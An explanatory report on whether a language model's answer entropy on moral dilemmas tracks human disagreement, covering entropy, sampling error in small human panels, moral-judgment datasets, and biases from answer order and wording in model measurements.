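# Does a language model's uncertainty track human disagreement on moral dilemmas?

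## The question and the terms it needs

A moral dilemma is a choice in which every option seems to do some wrong, and people who think carefully about one often reach different answers. Suppose a terminally ill parent, in constant pain, asks a grown child for help to die. If 100 people were asked what the child should do, 55 might say refuse and 45 might say help. Now suppose a large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is asked the same question 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time, and answers "refuse" 99 times and "help" once. The model's usual answer matches the majority's, so it does well on a simple score of agreement, but its answers vary much less than people's do. This report is about whether, over many dilemmas, a model's answers vary more on the questions that divide people more.

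Both figures are invented but plausible. The dilemma comes from MoralChoice, a survey of 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In the survey's version the dying parent is a mother, and four commercial models, including GPT-4, each gave refusal a probability of at least 75%. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), four somewhat later models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3, answered moral scenarios repeatedly. All four were generally consistent, and o3 varied most. The prompts demanded a clear stance, which may have made the answers look firmer than they would in ordinary use. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* describes Americans in May 2026 as nearly evenly split on the morality of doctor-assisted suicide, which is similar to a child helping a parent die but not the same act.

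### Two distributions and their entropy

The *human response distribution* is the share of people in a group who choose each answer to a question, which in the example is 0.55 and 0.45. The *model output distribution* is the probability that a model gives each answer to a question, here about 0.99 and 0.01.

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example answers and on human or automated ratings, which changes the probabilities. Researchers can sometimes read the model output distribution directly from the token probabilities. Otherwise, they can estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

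Comparing the spread of the two distributions takes one number for each. The usual choice is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share or probability of answer $k$, and the sum runs over all the answers. Entropy is the average surprise of the answers, weighted by how often each one occurs. An answer with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 0 bits for an answer that always occurs, 1 bit for one that occurs half the time, and about 3.32 bits for one that occurs a tenth of the time. An answer that nobody gives adds nothing to the sum. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits.

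| Split between two answers | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 |
| 55/45 | 0.99 |
| 70/30 | 0.88 |
| 90/10 | 0.47 |
| 99/1 | 0.08 |

*Human entropy* is the entropy of the human response distribution and measures disagreement. *Output entropy* is the entropy of the model output distribution and measures the model's uncertainty. In the example, human entropy is 0.99 and output entropy is 0.08.

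Entropy changes little near an even split and sharply near unanimity. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 lowers it by only 0.03 bits, while going from 90/10 to 99/1 lowers it by 0.39. Entropy also does not depend on which answer is ahead. If 90% of people answer "refuse" and a model answers "help" 90% of the time, the two entropies are identical even though the model and the majority disagree.

The scale also depends on the number of answers, because a third option raises the maximum from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits. Some researchers use natural logarithms instead of base 2. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, for example, has two actions and a category for refusals, and gives its maximum as 1.10 nats, which equals about 1.58 bits. Entropies from different studies can't be compared directly without checking the number of answers and the base of the logarithm.

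### Three things called uncertainty

The word "uncertainty" covers disagreement between people, hesitation within one person, and variation in a model's answers. Human entropy captures only the disagreement. Two towns could both split 50/50 over the dying parent for different reasons. In the first, half the residents are sure that the child must refuse and the other half are just as sure that the child must help. In the second, every resident is torn between the two answers and picks more or less at random when an interviewer insists on one. Both towns have a human entropy of 1 bit, so we can't tell them apart from the counts.

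A second interview a week later would distinguish the two towns. Each resident of the first town gives the same answer as before. The second town again splits about 50/50, but roughly half of its residents have changed sides.

People can also all give the same answer while each is uncertain. If everyone in a third town is torn but leans very slightly towards refusal, and everyone answers according to that lean, the answers are unanimous and their entropy is zero. Similarly, economic forecasters can all name the same figure for next year's exchange rate while each privately considers it little better than a guess.

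Real populations seem to be divided both between groups and within them. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say medical aid in dying is morally permissible* (2026) reports that 35% of American adults called it morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 34% called it acceptable and 29% said it was not a moral issue. Some of this division is between groups, since 5% of atheists called it morally wrong, compared with 60% of White evangelical Protestants. But while the atheists were nearly unanimous, 38% of the evangelicals saw nothing morally wrong with the practice, which makes them about as divided as the country on whether it is wrong.

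Questions with more answer options show the hesitation. Catholic News Agency reports that in a poll of 1,200 adults by Lifeway, a Christian publishing and research organisation, 1 in 5 strongly agreed that asking for such help is morally acceptable, 30% somewhat agreed, and 17% were unsure. A yes-or-no question would have grouped the first two together and made the unsure pick a side.

One way to study hesitation is to ask people the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which one death would save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from one side of the question to the other. Instability varied by dilemma, much as disagreement does, with the share that crossed ranging from 8% to 20%. This is indirect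 evidence of hesitation, because a person can be quite sure of one answer and quite sure of the opposite a week later without ever feeling torn.

The other way to tell individual uncertainty from disagreement is to ask people whether they are unsure. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) did this in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using pictures of digits rather than moral dilemmas. Their 480 participants marked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits a picture might show. One of their summary methods counts "yes" and "unsure" alike, turns each person's marks into a distribution, and averages over people. Under that method, ten people who each hesitate between a 4 and a 9 produce the same average as five who are sure of the 4 and five who are sure of the 9. Counting how many people marked at least one "unsure" separates the two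 cases. On average, 14% did so for ordinary handwritten digits and 42% for artificially ambiguous ones. Most moral surveys don't provide this count, so a researcher who has only the share of people giving each answer cannot tell whether they were individually unsure or disagreed with each other.

The child may be unsure of the facts, such as how long the parent has left or whether treatment would relieve the pain. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what is right, and it can remain after every fact is settled.

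A third term is variation in a model's answers. One hundred answers from one model come from a single respondent with fixed probabilities, so the spread among them can't be disagreement between respondents. The closest human counterpart would be one person who answers 100 times with no memory of the earlier answers. Even that comparison assumes a lot, since the variation may come only from random token sampling and not from anything like weighing two sides.

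Output entropy also doesn't depend on tone. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) counts a model as certain when it reliably picks the same action, however confident or hesitant its wording. If a model opens every reply with a paragraph on how painful the choice is but recommends refusal in all 100 replies, its output entropy is zero.

### The test in outline

The test takes a set of dilemmas, say 200, that people have already answered, and gives a model the same questions with the same answer options. The researcher computes the human entropy and the output entropy for each dilemma, ranks the dilemmas by each, and measures how well the two orders agree with a *rank correlation* (usually Spearman's rho), which runs from -1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the model's answers tend to vary more where people disagree more, a value near 0 means that the two orders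 are nearly unrelated, and a negative value means that the model's answers tend to vary less where people disagree more. A single dilemma can't show whether the orders agree, even if its human and output entropies are far apart. Suppose output entropy is 0.08 bits on the dying parent, 0.03 on a white lie and 0.001 on stopping for a pedestrian. If people divide most over the parent and least over the pedestrian, the two orders match perfectly, although the model's answers barely vary on any of the three.

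The comparison is between the spread of answers across people and the spread within one model, and someone could fairly object that these are different kinds of thing. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compare the two, arguing that people commonly use a single model to answer the same sort of question repeatedly. That seems a good enough reason to make the measurement, but it doesn't make output entropy a measure of disagreement or hesitation.

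### Why the answer matters

People do bring such questions to models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, people sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Ethics was a fairly small category among the nine subject areas, since health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these conversations. The count probably understates how often people asked moral questions, because the study classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, and a moral question about a dying parent could easily be counted under health.

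The advice can also change people's moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed people a conversation in which ChatGPT advised for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. Among those who read advice to push, 70% judged pushing right, compared with 27% of those who read advice against it. The results did not differ significantly when ChatGPT gave its recommendation without an argument (77% and 23%). Krügel and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 and chose a dilemma on which advice had already proved unusually influential, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other questions.

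A smaller and newer experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that the moral ratings of 53 participants shifted, and that the shifts were stronger two weeks later. Unlike an ordinary assistant, that chatbot had instructions to persuade.

The early ChatGPT recommended pushing in some conversations and not pushing in others, so its influence on a large number of users would partly cancel out. The 99-to-1 model would move nearly all the users it influences in the same direction, and a user couldn't tell from a single conversation that almost half the population would have answered differently. Dickerson and colleagues make this point about donor kidneys. In their 14 choices between two patients, 17.31% of people's choices went against the majority, while minority answers made up between 0.24% and 6.19% of each model's output. They argue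 that a single dominant answer hides reasonable disagreement, and that patients or doctors may find it harder to contest a recommendation that looks authoritative than one presented as one of several defensible options.

A good model need not answer "refuse" 55 times and "help" 45. Each person who asks gets one answer, so a model that matched the population would give that person the result of a weighted coin toss, which Krügel and colleagues count among the dangers of chatbot advice. A model could also tell every user, in the same words, that people divide almost evenly on the question, explain why, and then recommend refusal. Its output entropy would be zero even though it had disclosed the disagreement.

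## Measuring disagreement among people

Human entropy describes a whole population, but researchers only have answers from a sample of it. In some moral datasets, most dilemmas have fewer than ten answers. Researchers usually calculate the share of the sample that gave each answer, then put these shares into the entropy formula as if they were the population's shares. Statisticians call the result the *plug-in estimate*.

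With three respondents and two possible answers, the plug-in estimate of entropy can only be 0 bits (if all three agree) or 0.92 bits (if one dissents). If the population splits 50/50, the correct value is 1 bit, but three randomly chosen people will all agree a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0. Five respondents allow three values (0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits), but they will still all agree about 17% of the time on a dilemma that divides the population 70/30.

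### Sampling error and bias

Larger samples help, but slowly. If a share $p$ of the population gives an answer, the share in a sample of $n$ independent respondents has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a population is evenly split on a dilemma, the standard error of the share measured from 30 respondents is about 9 percentage points. Roughly a third of such samples will split more unevenly than 59/41. Halving the standard error requires four times as many respondents.

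The plug-in estimate is also too low on average. When a population splits evenly, any chance error makes the sample look more agreed than the population, whichever side the error favours. Away from an even split the errors partly cancel. If the true split is 70/30, a sample of 60/40 raises the entropy by 0.09 bits, but a sample of 80/20 lowers it by 0.16. For $K$ answers and $n$ respondents, the average shortfall is approximately

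$$\frac{K-1}{2n\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

which comes to 0.036 bits for two answers and 20 respondents. The usual remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds this amount back, counting only the answers that somebody actually gave. It works poorly for very small samples. With three respondents and an even split, the real shortfall is 0.31 bits and the formula gives 0.24.

If every dilemma has the same number of respondents, the correction adds the same amount to every dilemma that drew any disagreement, so it hardly affects the ranking. When the numbers differ, the ranking without the correction depends partly on how many people answered each question. For example, an evenly split dilemma with 20 respondents has an average plug-in entropy of about 0.96, slightly below the 0.97 of a 60/40 dilemma with thousands of respondents.

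Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), in *Scruples*, take another approach to small samples: they estimate how the true shares typically vary across a whole dataset, then update that starting point with the votes on each item. If the starting point counts as one vote for each of two answers, for example, five unanimous votes give estimated shares of 6/7 and 1/7, and an entropy of 0.59 bits instead of zero. Lourie and colleagues used the method to estimate the best score that any predictor of human answers could reach. In simulations with three annotators per item, their estimates of the best accuracy and cross-entropy were off by about 1%.

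Cross-entropy measures how surprising people's answers are, on average, under a set of predicted probabilities. It equals the entropy of the human answers when the predicted probabilities match the true share of people giving each answer. Lourie and colleagues estimated the best possible cross-entropy for one of their datasets, which consists of pairs of everyday actions. Their estimate implies an average human entropy of about 0.72 bits, roughly that of an 80/20 split. Small samples can give a good average like this because errors on thousands of items cancel, but they don't reliably rank dilemmas by disagreement. Two dilemmas with the same 4–1 count get the same estimate even if one divides the population far more than the other.

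### The order of the most contested dilemmas

Entropy barely changes near an even split, so sampling error affects the ranking most there. If one dilemma truly divides people 50/50 and another 60/40, and 30 people answer each, the 60/40 dilemma will rank as more contested 27% of the time and the two will tie another 14%. With 400 people each, the order is wrong less than 1% of the time. Thirty respondents are enough to distinguish a 50/50 dilemma from a 90/10 one. A ranking of 200 dilemmas can therefore separate the contested from the settled quite well even when the order of the 50 most contested is mostly noise.

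Some researchers measure disagreement by the minority share, the fraction of people who chose the less common answer, instead of entropy. This spreads out the values near an even split. With two answers, though, entropy rises whenever the minority share rises, so both measures give the same ranking of dilemmas, with the same errors.

### Split-half reliability

*Split-half reliability* measures how closely a ranking of dilemmas would match one from a new sample of respondents. For each dilemma, the researcher randomly divides the respondents into two halves and computes the entropy of each half's answers. She then ranks the dilemmas by each set of entropies and computes the rank correlation between the two rankings. Because the correlation depends on how the respondents happen to be divided, she repeats the procedure many times, perhaps 1,000, and averages the results. The closer the average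 is to 0, the more the ranking reflects noise.

Because each half has only half the respondents, the average correlation $r$ understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula converts an average correlation of 0.60 between halves into an estimated reliability of 0.75 for the full sample. It assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent and equal in size, which only roughly holds for entropies. It also can't correct for very small samples. With five respondents, one half has only two people, so its entropy must be either 0 or 1 bit.

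Reliability also depends on how widely the dilemmas vary in the disagreement they produce. Thirty respondents per item may be enough for a set that ranges from dilemmas most people agree on, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, to ones that divide them, such as whether to help a parent die. But if every dilemma falls between a 50/50 and a 60/40 split, a 9-point sampling error is nearly as large as the whole range, and reliability will be poor. Researchers should report reliability for the dilemmas they actually use, especially because noise in the human ranking lowers the correlation that even a perfect model could reach.

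### Whose disagreement the data record

Many of the larger collections come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Lourie and colleagues collected posts and verdicts from this forum for the Anecdotes part of Scruples. For the Dilemmas part, they took actions from the posts, paired them at random and asked crowd workers which was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

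Russo, Röttger and colleagues (*The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, 2025) and Chen, Shin and colleagues (*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, 2026) built smaller datasets from the same forum, with more verdicts per post.

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) reports 40 million decisions made there by people from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios vary in features such as the characters' ages and numbers and whether the pedestrians are obeying the law, so the data are good for estimating how much each feature matters but less convenient for ranking fixed dilemmas. The site's "classic" mode is better for ranking because everyone answered the same three trolley problems. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad,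 Dsouza et al., 2020) analyses 70,000 people's responses to them.

| Data | Dilemmas | Answers per dilemma | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, Anecdotes | 32,766 | median 8 | Reddit commenters, 2018–2019 |
| Lourie and colleagues, Dilemmas | 10,000 | 5 in the training set | vetted crowd workers |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618 | 32 on average | Reddit commenters, 2024 |
| Chen and colleagues, source posts | 135 | median 215 | Reddit commenters, 2020 or earlier |
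| Chen and colleagues, survey | 135 | 32 on average | paid online participants |
| Awad and colleagues, classic mode | 3 | about 70,000 | website visitors in 42 countries |

No source in the table combines many dilemmas, many answers to each and a representative sample. The classic mode has almost no sampling error, but Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of its participants were young, college-educated men. It also has only three dilemmas, which is too few for a useful rank correlation. The Reddit sets contain judgments only from people who chose to read a stranger's story and comment on it.

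Lourie and colleagues screened the workers who labeled the Dilemmas data with a method that scores people partly by how well they agree with others. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove some who hold unusual views, which would lower the measured entropy. Pairing actions at random probably raises it. Lourie and colleagues note that the two actions often come from unrelated situations and that neither is clearly worse, so workers may split because the comparison is odd and not because their values conflict.

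Readers can also be overconfident in results from small panels when counts are reported as percentages. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives human probabilities of 20% and 80% for a pair of actions from the Dilemmas data, a split that one dissenter among five people would produce. A standard 95% confidence interval for four votes out of five runs from about 38% to 96%, so we can't be sure which action most people would favour.

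Researchers also handle the five Reddit verdicts in different ways. Suppose that out of 100 commenters, 50 blame the other person, 20 blame the post's author and 30 blame everyone. Keeping all three verdicts gives an entropy of 1.49 bits. Russo and colleagues keep only the verdicts that blame one side, which would leave a 50–20 split and 0.86 bits. Chen and colleagues ask whether the post's author is at fault, alone or with others, which would give an even split and 1 bit. All of these choices are acceptable, but the comparison means little unless the model gets the same answer options as the people.

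A model should ideally read the same text as the people it is compared with. Russo and colleagues had a language model rewrite the posts, so that the models they tested would be less likely to recognise them from training, and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. The precaution is sensible, but the commenters judged the original posts, and a rewrite may lose the details that divided them.

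A survey designed to measure disagreement avoids most of these problems. The researcher chooses whom to ask, shows people and models the same words, and collects each answer in private. But every answer costs money, so such surveys usually cover few dilemmas. The kidney-allocation survey covered 14 choices, and Lourie and colleagues asked 1,000 extra people about only 20 of their pairs.

### Pooling communities

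When a dataset combines several communities, part of its entropy comes from differences between them. If community $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the respondents and has entropy $H_g$, then

$$H_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_g w_g H_g + D$$

where $D$ is zero if all the communities have the same shares and positive otherwise. If two communities of equal size split 90/10 and 10/90, each has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the pooled answers split evenly and have an entropy of 1 bit. The other 0.53 bits are disagreement between the communities.

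Pooling can therefore change which dilemma ranks as more contested. Suppose a second dilemma splits both communities 70/30. Its entropy is 0.88 bits, both pooled and within each community, so it ranks below the first dilemma in the pooled data but above it in either community alone. A model could match one ranking but not the other. Neither ranking is the true one, so the researcher has to decide whose disagreement the model's answers should track.

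In the classic mode, people in all 42 countries were most willing to sacrifice one person to save five workers when it meant diverting a trolley towards one worker (a country average of 81%). They were less willing when that worker's body was needed to stop the trolley (72%), and least willing when someone had to push a man off a footbridge (51%). Awad and colleagues also compared the gaps between these figures across countries. Among countries with larger samples, national differences in the gap between the first two cases faded, as noise would. Differences in the gap between the second and third became more pronounced, which suggests real cultural differences over the footbridge.

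The three sacrifices have the same order of acceptance everywhere, but their order of disagreement can vary. At the average acceptance levels, the entropies are 0.70, 0.86 and 1.00 bits, so the footbridge is the most contested case. In a hypothetical country where 60%, 50% and 30% of people accepted the three sacrifices, the order of acceptance would be the same, but the footbridge would be the least contested, at 0.88 bits. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes the same general pattern in earlier research, with a common order of acceptance and levels that vary by country.

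Pooled data also give the most weight to the communities that supply the most answers. MIT News reported that 130 countries each supplied at least 100 responses to the Moral Machine, so about 100 other countries and territories supplied fewer.

### Controversy and certainty

Even a large sample of verdicts from one community doesn't show how sure people are of their answers. Chen and colleagues measured certainty separately from disagreement, using 54,827 verdicts on 135 Reddit posts. They define *controversy* as the share of verdicts on the minority side, which ranks posts in the same order as two-answer entropy. *Group certainty* is the share of comments on each side that sound certain. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo rated every comment's certainty on a four-point scale, and only the top rating counted as certain. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but they measure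 tone, and someone who writes bluntly may still have doubts.

The two measures can give different results. In one post, the author had called a friend fat after the friend called her a twig. The verdicts split 54 to 46 against the author, for an entropy of just under 1 bit, but 39% of the majority sounded certain, compared with 90% of the minority. Across the 135 posts, the majority was usually more certain when the minority was below about 30%, but either side could be more certain when the split was nearly even.

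Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment to see whether this information affects people's judgments. Each of 2,159 participants judged two of the dilemmas and rated their own confidence. They then saw how the Reddit verdicts had split, how certain each side sounded, or both, and judged again. A control group labelled the topic of the dilemma instead. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed verdict or became less confident. Judgments weakened in 5.3% of cases in the control group, 10.6% when participants saw only the certainty, 15.9% when they saw only the split, and 12.1% when they saw both. All three displays also increased the share of people who became more confident.

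Participants who saw only the split weakened their views 27.3% of the time if they were in the minority and 7.9% if they were in the majority. Those who also saw how certain each side was weakened their views less when their own side was more certain, while the opposing side's certainty had no clear effect. Random assignment supports the comparisons between displays. The results about each side's certainty are weaker evidence because they partly compare different dilemmas, which may differ in other ways.

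The experiment also casts some doubt on whether forum data records independent opinions. Users of r/AmItheAsshole can read earlier comments before they post, although these appear below the reply box. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to a post, partly to make the verdicts more independent. Chen and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, partly because votes tend to accumulate on the leading verdict. Commenters could still read each other's comments in both cases. If people in the minority tend to waver, a thread may show less disagreement than the same people would have expressed in private. Split-half reliability wouldn't reveal this, because both halves of the sample could have read the same comments.

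## Measuring uncertainty in a model's answers

A researcher can put the same dilemma to a model thousands of times, so sample size is less of an obstacle than with people. But the model's output distribution for that dilemma can vary considerably depending on how she asks the question and counts the replies. She can read token probabilities, sample answers, average over several versions of the question, or ask the model to state its uncertainty as a number.

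### Reading token probabilities

A language model computes its token probabilities from scores, using the *softmax* function. For answers with scores $z_k$, it gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that researchers can often choose. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest token, and at 0 the software always picks that token. An 80/20 split at a temperature of 1 becomes 94/6 at 0.5, and its entropy falls from 0.72 bits to 0.32.

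Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten open Llama and Mistral models survey questions with lettered answers and asked for the letter of the answer each model most agreed with. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next token, then rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1. They call the entropy of the resulting distribution *choice entropy*. This method needs only one run of the model per question and has no sampling error, so it can distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 0.9999.

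Rescaling hides how likely the model was to answer with either letter. Suppose "A" and "B" each have a probability of 0.03, and the other 0.94 belongs to words that would begin a refusal or a comment. The choice entropy is 1 bit, although the model would rarely pick either letter. A study that uses choice entropy should also report the total probability of the letters.

Next-token probabilities may also be a poor guide to what the model would write. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that when a model's first-token probabilities and its written answer disagreed, the written answer was more stable when the options were reordered. If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning. Suppose half of a model's chains of reasoning lead to a 99% chance of "refuse" and the other half to a 99% chance of "help".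 The entropy of the final answer is then 0.08 bits after each chain, even though the model's answers overall split evenly. Researchers have to sample many chains to see this split. Users also can't get token probabilities from some commercial models, which leaves sampling as the only option.

### MoralChoice and repeated sampling

In the MoralChoice survey, Scherrer and colleagues developed a way to measure a model's uncertainty about moral dilemmas. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* later adapted their entropy measure. Each scenario in the survey has a short context and two possible actions, at least one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "do not deceive". In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into her. Neither action is clearly better in the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as the one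 about the dying mother. Language models drafted most of the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them.

Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the actions in both orders. One template asked the model to answer with a letter, one asked it to copy out the action it preferred, and one asked whether it preferred the first action to the second, yes or no. At a temperature of 1, they collected ten answers from each model to each form of a high-ambiguity scenario (60 in all) and five to each form of a low-ambiguity one.

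A model can express the same choice in many ways, such as "A", "(A)" or "I refuse". The *action likelihood* adds up the probabilities of every text $s$ that expresses a choice of action $a$ in scenario $x$:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $c(a)$ is the set of all such texts. Nobody can list them all, so Scherrer and colleagues sampled $M$ answers to each question form $z$ and used matching rules to assign each answer to an action. The share of answers assigned to action $a$ is the estimate $p_z(a)$. Averaging these shares over the six forms gives $\bar p(a)$, and the entropy of that average is the *marginal action entropy*.

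This entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_z \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first part is the *question-form-specific entropy*, which measures how much the answers vary when the wording and order stay fixed. The second part measures how much the answers change between forms. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Scherrer and colleagues subtract the second part from 1 and call the result *question-form consistency*. The equation has the same structure as the one for pooled communities, with question forms in place of communities.

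Sampling error slightly exaggerates the inconsistency between forms. If a model were equally likely to give either answer on every form, its true inconsistency would be zero, but the estimate from ten answers per form would average about 0.06 bits.

The sampling temperature also affects the measured entropy. Scherrer and colleagues explain that sampling at a temperature of 1, without discarding unlikely tokens, preserves the model's original probabilities. When they repeated the survey on six models and always took the most likely token, the question-form-specific entropy necessarily fell to zero, and any remaining entropy came from differences between question forms.

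Most of the 28 models strongly favoured the common-sense action in low-ambiguity scenarios and were much less certain in high-ambiguity ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, often had a clear preference in the high-ambiguity scenarios too. Their marginal action entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which is about the entropy of an 80/20 split. A mixture of even splits and unanimous answers can also produce this average.

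Six small models were unusually uncertain even in low-ambiguity scenarios, and the two parts of the entropy reveal two sources of this uncertainty. Three models from OpenAI answered any one question form fairly consistently but changed their answers between forms, while the other three, from Google and BigScience, gave varying answers even to the same form.

The contrast between the two sets suggests that output entropy rises with ambiguity, but comparing two broad groups can't show whether a model's answers vary most on the high-ambiguity scenarios that divide people most. The published labels can't be used to test this either. Three annotators labelled each scenario, and for the high-ambiguity set they judged only whether each action broke particular rules, such as whether it deceived someone. They didn't say which action they would choose, so human entropy can't be computed. For the low-ambiguity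 set, the annotators also judged whether the first action was clearly preferable, and the researchers removed scenarios that most annotators found ambiguous. Testing whether output entropy tracks human entropy would require new human answers to the same scenarios.

### When answer order creates entropy

Suppose a model always picks whichever option is listed first. It chooses "refuse" with probability 1 when "refuse" is first and probability 0 when "help" is first. Averaging over the two orders gives a 50/50 split and an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for a model that is evenly split in both orders.

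| How often the model picks "refuse" | Average entropy within an order | Inconsistency between orders | Entropy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in both orders | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% when it comes first, 0% when second | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% when it comes first, 60% when second | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 100% in both orders | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The always-first model's entropy doesn't show which dilemmas are hard, because the model would also score 1 bit on whether to stop for the pedestrian. The 1 bit does arguably reflect that the model has no preference between the actions themselves.

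Using a single order doesn't remove the effect of position bias. Suppose a model scores "refuse" 1 point higher than "help" because of its content, and adds 1 point to whichever option comes first. When "refuse" comes first, it leads by 2 points and the entropy is 0.53 bits. When "help" comes first, the options tie and the entropy is 1 bit. Without position bias, the entropy would be 0.84 bits. A ranking of dilemmas by entropy that uses one fixed order could therefore place the same question near the top or well below it, depending on which option happened to come first.

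Researchers with access to token probabilities can try to remove the bias before computing the entropy. *Bits or permutations?* describes a method, PriDe, that estimates a model's general preference for particular answer letters from a few reordered questions and then corrects for it on the other questions. For models that return only text, *GYROval* (2026) argues that presenting the options in different orders is the only workable remedy. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, nor does asking it to reason step by step. Because reordering can itself create entropy, a study that uses it should report that entropy separately from the rest.

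Newer models still have these biases. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Huang tested some models at several levels of reasoning, which made 23 configurations, and collected 1.35 million answers. Separate questions asked whether the model approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, and Huang varied the order and labels of the answer options. Every configuration showed at least one bias distinguishable from zero.

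On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed second. Such a model would look highly uncertain under MoralChoice's yes-or-no template, because a "no" favours whichever action comes second in the question. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no bias towards either word, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of 0.42 towards the answer that affirmed what was asked. Reordering the options wouldn't reveal this bias. It adds to the entropy if a researcher averages over the "approve" and "oppose" versions of a question, and shifts the model's apparent preference if she uses only one version.

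Position bias can also carry some information about how close a dilemma is for the model. Huang models the probability of choosing an action in two versions of a question as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, $\theta$ is the model's preference between the two actions (from -1 to 1), $m$ is the strength of the bias, and $s$ sets how gradually the choice changes. Take $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$. If $\theta$ is 0, the choice usually flips with the order, and the averaged answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If $\theta$ is 0.8, the bias is too weak to matter, and the entropy is 0.03 bits. A moderate bias therefore creates most of its entropy on the dilemmas where the model's preference is weakest, which fits earlier findings that order effects arise when a model is uncertain between its top choices. This only helps if the bias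 is about equally strong on every dilemma. A bias much stronger than any preference turns the model into the always-first one.

The order of the answer options can matter for single questions even when it barely changes the average over a dataset. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested one model on questions about social bias that included an "unknown" option. Using one fixed order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the order changed. Errors that cancel in the average can still change how questions rank, as they can with small human samples.

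The order of the options also affects people. *GYROval* mentions survey research in which people tend to favour early options when they read a question and late ones when they hear it. Ideally, the model should get the options in the same orders as the human respondents.

The choice of wordings is harder to settle. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their three templates equally and acknowledge that different weights could lead to different conclusions. A model might answer consistently across three English templates but change its answer when a user describes the dilemma in her own words.

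### Refusals and invalid answers

Models sometimes decline to choose, so researchers have to decide how to count refusals. Scherrer and colleagues exclude invalid answers, but if a question form gets no valid answers, they assign each action a probability of 0.5. A model that refuses every question form of a scenario therefore has an entropy of 1 bit, even though it responded the same way every time.

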